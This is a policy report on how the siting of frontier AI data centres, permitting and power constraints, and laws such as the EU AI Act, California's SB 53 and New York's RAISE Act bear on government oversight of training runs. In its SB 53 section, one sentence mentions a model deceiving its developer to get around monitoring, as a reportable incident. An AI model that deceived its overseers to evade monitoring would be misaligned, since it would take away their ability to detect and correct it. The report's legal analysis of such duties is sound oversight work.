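# How the location of frontier AI data centres shapes which governments can oversee training runs

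## What a frontier training run needs and who can claim authority over it

A frontier training run is the months-long computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It takes place in a data centre, a building that houses thousands of computers and supplies their power and cooling. The country where the data centre is located is the host state. The companies behind the run are often headquartered in another country, their home state. Most of the chips are designed in the United States, which controls their export. Three or more governments can therefore claim authority over a single training run.

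A government can have authority over a data centre's site without knowing what the machines there are doing. This weakens the host government's claim to authority over a training run, which at first seems the strongest because the host has the building, the power lines and the police. How far hosting lets a government oversee training, and whether that oversight could make a dangerous model less likely, depends on what a run needs and who supplies it.

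### What a run consumes

A model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, so anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. During training, the chips pass data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training takes more computation than any other part of developing a model (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

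Frontier runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, sells its GB300 chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72. Each chip has a power rating of 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so the AI chips in one rack can draw about 100 kilowatts, excluding the other processors, the network and the pumps. The chips must constantly exchange results because each adjustment to the weights depends on the work of all of them. A slow link leaves expensive hardware idle, so developers usually put the chips in one place. A run occupies this cluster for weeks or months, during which the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which the run can resume after a fault.

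Once training ends, people put the model to use, and the computing that produces each answer is called inference. Companies like to place inference near their customers because users are waiting for replies. Training takes in data and produces weights with no user waiting, and the traffic that has to be fast stays inside the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training runs as "far less location-dependent". A developer in California can train a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi and serve it to users in Europe.

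The line between training and inference is blurring. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that models now gain ability during inference, by reasoning for longer or by sampling many answers. In one example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another, which makes up the difference during inference. Oversight of training sites misses ability gained during inference, but it covers the stage that produces the weights. Existing compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which a law's duties apply) are also tied to that stage.

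### How long a run takes

The length of a run follows from one division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

A real export approval supplies the numbers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department cleared the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* specifies the GB300. For a rack of 72, Nvidia lists 360 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. That figure assumes a shortcut called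 sparsity, which skips half of the multiplications and which large training runs seldom use. Halving it and dividing by 72 gives 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. With an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

So either firm could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month if it put every chip into one cluster and used the cluster only for that run. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take a little over three days.

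The training time depends on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision. At 30 per cent utilisation, the larger run takes 44 days. If it instead uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, it takes under 17 days. In its approval, the Commerce Department may also have counted "superchips", Nvidia's term for units that hold two AI chips. If so, each firm could buy 70,000 AI chips and the run would take half as long.

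At 1,400 watts each, 35,000 chips draw 49 megawatts (MW), and the rest of the equipment adds a good deal more. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 chips of the slightly older GB200 type on more than 200 MW by December 2025. The same ratio gives at least 70 MW for 35,000 chips, so 100 MW per country is a reasonable round figure with some allowance for cooling and the GB300's higher power use. The study describes a 100 MW data centre as large but "no longer frontier-training scale". The formula supports this description. Abilene's 100,000 chips, which match the GB300 in 16-bit speed, would finish 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days and a run ten times larger in about four months. The larger run would take most of a year on 35,000 chips. The approvals therefore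 brought a legally significant run within reach of a Gulf site, but were too small for it to match the leading American sites.

### The parties to one site

A typical site involves six parties, though one company may fill several of the roles. A landowner sells or leases the land. A power supplier provides electricity from the grid or from generators next door. A building owner puts up the data centre, and an operator runs the machines. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model on them. The chip designer, usually Nvidia, supplies the hardware. Chip ownership is separate from these roles, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

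Stargate UAE is under construction in Abu Dhabi, but the AI developer, OpenAI, and the chip designer, Nvidia, are American. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI is the user, while reported export agreements suggest that G42, the American cloud company Oracle, or both can buy the hardware from Nvidia.

### Grounds for authority

A government needs a legal basis to regulate any of these parties. A fact that provides this basis, such as location or nationality, is called a jurisdictional hook. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main principles of jurisdiction as they apply to data centres.

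Territory is the most familiar basis for authority. A state may regulate conduct on its own soil, which gives the host state its claim. It may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on its soil, which Richardson and colleagues treat as part of the same principle. A country with no large data centres could therefore claim authority if a model trained abroad did harm within its borders. Nationality is another basis, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

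A government could claim authority over many data centres abroad through the nationality of their operators. Richardson and colleagues gathered 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and looked for the operator of each. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value, which served as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects that reported AI uses, the American share was 56 per cent by value. These figures are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are hard to see from public sources, and the researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36 per cent of the total. Even so, a country that builds data centres at home to escape foreign authority may still be exposed to it if a foreign company operates them.

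Governments' legal claims can overlap, and a claim does not by itself give a government control. Richardson and colleagues write that whether a government gets its way depends on its enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements. The host government has an advantage over a distant home state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has spent billions on buildings in its territory than with one that serves the country from another continent, though they concede that the host "does not automatically control the models trained there".

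Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, offer a compact way to sort a country's position. They break the idea into three levels:

1. how much AI computing capacity stands on the country's territory;
2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
3. the nationality of the vendors whose chips do the computing.

A country can do well on one level and badly on the next. Once Stargate UAE opens, the Emirates will have a great deal of AI computing capacity on their territory, part of it probably Emirati-owned, but all of it will run on American chips. The vendor's nationality matters because the chip-exporting government can act before the hardware leaves. The US Commerce Department, for example, made its Gulf approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. The second level concerns owners, while Richardson and colleagues looked at operators.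 The two can be different companies from different countries, and the operator has direct access to the machines.

### Four acts of oversight

"Oversight" covers several activities that need quite different powers. Four are worth keeping apart:

- Knowing that a run exists, including who is training, where, and on roughly what scale.
- Examining the run, by inspecting records, security or the model itself.
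- Attaching conditions, so that a permit, a power connection or a chip shipment depends on the company's accepting certain duties. When the permission is an export licence, such a duty is a licence condition.
- Stopping the run, by legal order or by physical means.

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power makes these acts possible. Large clusters are detectable because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Computation is quantifiable, so a regulator can set a threshold and check whether a training run exceeds it. Chips are excludable because a supplier can withhold a physical object, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Their argument is good, but it concerns governments in general and doesn't establish which governments can perform which acts.

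In practice, being able to perform one of these acts also doesn't guarantee being able to perform another. Finding a building is fairly easy, even for outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which uses satellite images and permit records, had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026. But a government can't tell from this information whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering questions for customers. It may be able to cut the power to a site quickly and still have no way of learning whether it should.

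### Where the capacity stands now

Most of the world's large AI computing capacity is in the United States. The size of the majority depends on what one counts, but people often quote the published shares as if they all measured the same thing.

The lowest commonly cited figure comes from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm that tracks all of the big cloud companies' data centre activity, including ordinary web hosting and storage as well as AI. Epoch AI adds up the performance of known AI chip clusters by location, using a dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A newer estimate, published in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to determine where AI chips ended up. Another Epoch AI series groups chips by owner, regardless of location.

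| What the figure covers | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds | 54% | not given | Synergy, as quoted by Richardson and colleagues |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity acquired since 2022, from customs records | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity owned by five US companies, end of 2025 | 71% | not applicable | Epoch AI |

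Using the cluster measure, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of advanced AI clusters are in the United States and 14 per cent are in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same Epoch data, treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound because it includes only systems that Epoch could verify, and China discloses little. Customs records avoid that problem but miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the computing capacity there.

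Estimates of a country's share of AI computing also depend on the unit of measurement. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taipei on the customs estimate, puts China's share at about 18 per cent of the world total by number of chips. Its share of performance is much lower because many of its chips are slower. The same report puts the American share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent, so the gap was widening. Counts of facilities are the most misleading measure. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which covers the research by Hawkins and colleagues, reports 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which have the hardware for training. This makes capacity look widely spread, but a cloud region is a group of linked data centres of no fixed size, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of high-performance AI computing below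 5 per cent.

These figures help a would-be host compare the size of a site with the world's capacity, but they don't show who uses the machines, since developers can rent them from anywhere. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, will reach 1,000 MW in early 2028, with capacity equal to about two million H100s. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The site would equal about 12 per cent of that total, but the total has been more than tripling each year and will be far larger by the time the site is finished.

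## How power and permits decide where training sites are built

A frontier training site needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and few places can supply that much quickly. Developers therefore judge locations largely by time to power, the time from the decision to build a data centre until it has electricity and can operate. Much of that time is spent getting public approvals, each of which gives an authority the chance to reject or delay the project. In the United States many of these authorities are local, so a county board can reject a data centre that the national government wants.

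### From a plot of land to first operation

The developer, or a company building on its behalf, starts by securing land where local zoning rules allow an industrial building. A town council or county board usually decides the zoning, but sometimes voters do. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four measures in November 2026 that would have rezoned residential land to allow data centres. A national government may also have a veto at this stage if the investor is foreign. The United States, Australia, Canada and Japan all screen foreign investment.

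The developer then needs environmental permits, especially for equipment that burns fuel. In the United States, a state or county agency usually issues the air permit under federal rules. Agencies can save months by working in parallel. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that officials in New Carlisle, Indiana, handled the construction and air permits for a large Amazon and Anthropic site at the same time, and that nearly 500 MW was running within eighteen months.

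The grid connection is usually the slowest step. The developer applies to the local utility, and engineers study whether the existing lines and power stations can carry the new load at times of peak demand. If they can't, the project waits for upgrades. It also waits behind other applicants, many of them speculative. Industry insiders report that applicants drop two-thirds of data centres' power requests once they have to pay. The upgrades are slow. In North America, large transformers, which convert electricity between high and low voltages, take more than two years to arrive. New power stations also have to queue for a connection, which took an average of five years in the United States in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s.

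Connection rules greatly affect how long it takes to join the grid. Texas connects new power stations in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States, because its grid operator lets them start before the surrounding lines are ready and orders them to cut output when the lines are full. A similar approach could work for data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the European Union could fit in 110,000 MW of new data centres if the centres drew less power from the grid for 1 per cent of the time.

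In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put an AI project first. An American project has to satisfy utilities, regional grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments, any of which can delay it.

### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to measure how much the waiting matters. It compares a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries. Four are in Europe (Britain, Germany, France and Finland), and the others are the United States, Canada, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. The model calculates each site's present value from twelve years of costs and revenues, plus an estimate of what the business is worth at the end. For the American site, the present value is about $10 billion.

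The main assumptions are that a large technology company pays for the site out of its own cash, and that its GB200 chips rent for $10 an hour at first, are busy 70 per cent of the time and need replacing every four years. Revenue is assumed to be the same in every country, so only costs, taxes and timing differ. The results average a case in which the company waits for a grid connection and one in which it burns gas on site until the connection arrives.

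| Change to the American site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A year's delay lowers the site's lifetime value by about 5.5 per cent, a larger loss than if the power price doubled. The power price matters less because electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model's baseline. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the upfront cost, and their prices are much the same everywhere.

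Most of the delay figure follows from one assumption, the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later. The model uses 6 per cent. Pushing a $10 billion project back by a year therefore lowers its present value by about

$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

which is close to the model's answer. A higher rate would make delay more expensive. So would a value for being first: the model prices computing at rental rates, while a developer that trains a better model a year sooner may also take customers from its rivals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this advantage, but rental prices don't capture it. For a frontier developer, $543 million per 100 MW is probably too low.

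The claim that time outweighs price is less secure, because it depends on which changes are compared. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. In the model, doubling the American price costs $441 million, so tripling it would cost nearly $900 million, compared with roughly $500 million for Britain's ten-month lag behind the United States. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that expensive power could hurt a British site more than slow approval does.

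The Emirates rank first among the ten countries and the United States second. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. The ranking uses estimates of time to first operation made before the war with Iran disrupted building in the Gulf. A typical project took about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The ranking is sensitive to these times, and the United States would fall to fifth if its projects took a year longer.

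Speed explains only part of the Emirates' lead. In the model, an Emirati site is worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one. Two months of delay would account for a little over 1 percentage point of that, so most of the lead must come from other differences, such as taxes and costs. Even the full lead is small compared with the uncertainty about demand, since a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds 8.5 per cent to a site's value.

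The timelines are estimates, some based on little evidence. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues used 20 large projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are growing and because the sample probably favours fast projects. The Indian grid estimate of 39 months relies mainly on two data centres. The model also leaves out most of the zoning stage, when local governments can veto a project. It counts from a project's announcement or the start of construction, and companies usually announce a data centre only once they have a permit.

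### On-site gas and the Memphis case

A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating its own electricity, usually with gas turbines. This can bring a site into operation a year or more sooner, and developers of about 30 per cent of planned American data centres expect to use some on-site power. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first turbine permit within two weeks of the application.

When a data centre generates its own power, the grid operator no longer controls when it can open. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog, so the crucial approval comes from an air-quality agency instead. On-site solar power avoids these emissions but covers a great deal of land, so the developer again depends on planning authorities. One solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the main obstacle to the business.

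The best-known test of this arrangement is in and around Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now owned by SpaceX, opened its Colossus data centre there in July 2024. The city utility could provide 50 MW from an existing substation that summer, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, approved another 150 MW in November. xAI used turbines to supply the rest of the power it needed. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online digest of the case documents, reports that opponents counted as many as 35 turbines without an air permit from Shelby County, together able to produce more than 420 MW.

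The county health department decided that temporary turbines were "nonroad engines", a category of movable machinery that needs no such permit. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, appealed with a local environmental group. The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal in December by six votes to one, accepting xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone. The board did not rule on whether those turbines had needed permits. A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that treats turbines in long-term use at one site as stationary, even if they are portable.

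By then xAI had done much the same just across the state line. In the summer of 2025 it began running 18 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, for its second site, Colossus 2, and by June 2026 it had 57, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year, as DeSoto County News explains. In March 2026 the state approved permits for a permanent gas plant, which xAI expects to finish early in 2027.

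The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April 2026. The Clean Air Act, the main American air-pollution law, lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators don't act. In May the plaintiffs asked for an immediate order to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). In June the US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that the site was vital to military operations, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues*.

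The court has so far let the suit proceed, and in October it refused the Justice Department's request to end it. Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs, welcomed that decision in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 23 October the department filed a new claim that the suit could not proceed over the government's objection. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that Mississippi's regulator had found no need for permits and had declined to enforce any.

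On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over its Southaven turbines. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). She also held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, which removes one of xAI's main defences. That holding does not settle whether the company broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

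The case suggests that air permits are a weak check on a determined developer. xAI ran turbines at two sites before getting permits, and the local regulators accepted its reasoning both times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider such behaviour unusual, so other developers may not follow. But the authorities closest to the site had jurisdiction and chose not to use it, while private plaintiffs had to rely on a national law. If the plaintiffs win the order they want, a dispute over smog could cut power to what Musk called the world's first gigawatt training cluster.

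### Ballot measures and moratoriums

Other communities have tried to stop data centres before construction begins. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of them. Voters passed 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres, according to Bonatesta. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for developments including data centres.

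The measures differ widely in force. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. The restrictions that passed included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures, and that four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 MW, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

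A site limited to 25 MW could not compete with Abilene, but it could still host a large training run. At Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 25 MW would power about 12,500 chips. Under the same speed and utilisation assumptions as for the Gulf chip sales, these could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. A town that limits megawatts therefore also loosely limits the pace of training, although its voters were not asked about that.

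States have been slower to act than towns. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, which blocks new data centres above 50 MW for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). At the time, projects seeking more than 12,000 MW in total, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres, but counties and towns have passed most of the restrictions in force (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Larimer County, Colorado, for example, has a temporary moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national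 moratorium, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think is unlikely to take effect.

### What the permits cover

None of these restrictions regulates what a company may train. The November measures deal with land use, size, local consent and financial guarantees. New York's officials are using their pause to study the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Shelby County's permit for xAI limits nitrogen oxides over each twelve-month period. The voters' complaints that Trapnell lists are about water and electricity demand, land, noise and pressure on local utilities.

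Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to approve projects faster if they meet certain criteria. They leave the choice of criteria to local policymakers, but suggest clean energy, payment for grid upgrades, local economic benefits and willingness to accept curtailment (cuts in power use when the grid is under strain). Their suggestions don't include a safety test or a right to inspect a training run.

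It would be surprising if any local authority had attached a condition about AI models to a permit, though there are thousands of them and nobody has published a full survey. Air agencies get their powers from clean-air law and planning boards get theirs from land-use law, so a developer could challenge such a condition as outside their authority. Officials also approve a building years before anyone knows which models it will train, and the same machines can later be switched to inference. A planning board would need staff who could tell whether the operator was complying.

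Some of the opposition to data centres is about AI itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include job losses among the public's worries, along with energy prices and the environment. But residents who fear what AI will do can act only through land-use politics, which lets them block a building but gives them no say over a model the developer then trains elsewhere.

### Whether delay sends training abroad

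Supporters of faster building argue that domestic obstacles will push construction overseas, where American oversight is weaker. The model partly supports this argument. If a year's delay drops the United States from second to fifth, the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India all become better investments, at least on paper. A similar shift may already be happening within Europe, where some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because of the German grid.

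The evidence so far suggests that local resistance is not driving developers out of the United States. Building there takes about 24 months on average, which is still among the fastest times in the world, and the country's share of global AI computing capacity was still growing in the first half of 2026. An American developer that meets resistance can also try another county or state before looking as far away as Abu Dhabi. xAI moved its second set of turbines only a short distance, into Mississippi. The national average mostly reflects places that welcome data centres, such as Texas, so a ban in an Ohio town may add little to it if developers were already building elsewhere.

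This could change. The votes of November 2026 are too recent to show up in figures for completed sites, and the model starts too late to capture much of their effect anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that without on-site gas, American timelines "would look more like Germany's". Large turbines are now scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. If turbines run short while more states follow New York, the gap between the United States and its competitors could close. For now, the claim that delay is driving frontier training abroad is a forecast that the construction record doesn't support.

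The value of speed gives a prospective host something to bargain with. By the model's figures, getting a 100 MW site running a year sooner would be worth more than $500 million to the company. A government that could offer this could ask for a great deal in return, including access for inspectors, and a condition that caused no delay would cost the company little by comparison. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue more generally that governments able to shorten approval times have "significant flexibility to shape the bargains they strike". But the company can take its project to a rival host that asks for less, and the offer loses its value once the site has power.

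## Which laws already reach a training run, and whether location matters to them

Zoning boards and air agencies have no authority over what a company trains, so any duties concerning the model must come from other laws. The main AI laws apply to companies that sell a model in a particular market or that develop very large models. Only New York's law mentions where a model is developed, and it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 also did not depend on where the company had trained them.

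### The European Union's market rule

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The article does not mention where the model is trained. The Act covers a model trained in Texas and sold in France but, on a plain reading, not one trained in Finland and sold and used only in Brazil. An EU country that hosts a training site therefore gets no extra authority from the Act over what a company trains there.

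Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation covering how it trained the model, how much computation it used and how long training took. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider can show otherwise. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

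These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

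Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

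Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. But the third power covers the model's availability in the EU, and none of the three lets the Commission stop a training run. The Commission also has few staff to use these powers. Its AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

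### Notice to Brussels during a run

One EU duty can fall due during a training run. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble explains, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, that developers plan large runs and allocate the computing resources in advance. They can therefore tell well before a run ends that it will pass the threshold.

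In the 33-day run described above for the Gulf chips, the developer would pass the threshold after about three days. Even if it started counting the two-week notice period only then, it would owe notice by about day 17, halfway through the run. At Abilene, the same run would take less than 12 days, so the notice period could end after the run had finished. If the developer counted from the day it allocated the chips, notice would be due earlier in both cases.

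It is unclear how firmly this duty binds a company before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's life begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Once a model qualifies, its provider's duties cover everything from the start of that run. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, so a company in the middle of a run is arguably not yet a provider.

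The two positions are compatible if the notice duty binds only companies that later sell the model in Europe. In that case, the Commission could probably punish a missed notice only after the release. A developer that never intends to sell there could reasonably conclude that it owes no notice.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its duties depend on developing a model rather than selling one. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including computation it still plans to use. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*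 (2025) do not mention where the chips are, so a large Californian company owes the state the same reports whether it trains in San Jose or Abu Dhabi.

Those reports are mostly about the company's methods. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights. Every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That could happen before release. But the developer does not have to tell the state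 that a training run has started, and its fuller report on each model is due only at release.

New York copied most of this in its RAISE Act but added references to place. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before doing any of the three in the state.

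The Act's coverage of models developed in New York is the closest any of these laws comes to a duty triggered by training on a government's own soil. It adds little, because most frontier developers offer their models to New Yorkers and the Act would cover them wherever they trained. The place of development matters only for a model that a company develops in New York and does not offer there. The Act doesn't define "developed", which could equally refer to where the engineers work or where the chips are.

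The Act requires the disclosure statement to give the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. It does not require the company to list data centres, chips or planned runs, although the office may ask for more. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. By comparison, renting 35,000 chips would cost $8.4 million a day at the $10 an hour per chip that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. Other offences, such as failing to report an incident or breaking the company's own safety framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is unlikely to get a large new training site soon because of its moratorium.

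Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act three months later.

### South Korea and other possible hosts

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Its safety duties begin at 10^26 FLOP of training computation, a threshold the government set by decree. As in the EU, jurisdiction depends on a connection to the domestic market, and the amount of training computation determines which models are big enough to regulate.

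None of eight other current or possible hosts (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore, India, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom) appears to have a law in force that imposes safety duties on a company because it trains a large model there. Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties. Singapore and India have relied on voluntary guidelines, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Saudi Arabia has published a draft law on data centres that serve foreign customers. Malaysia and Norway have been preparing AI legislation, so this may change there, but Norway plans to adopt the EU Act, whose duties apply when a model is placed on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

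### How Washington withdrew two models

The United States has no federal statute on frontier training, but it has a voluntary arrangement and export controls, and it used both in June 2026.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The review period is up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order does not require developers to get a licence. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that it could not lawfully have required one, because it invokes no statute that would allow such a requirement.

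Others doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Whether or not the arrangement is voluntary, the review covers a finished model, and the government needs the developer's cooperation to carry it out.

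The export controls were much blunter. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The company could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

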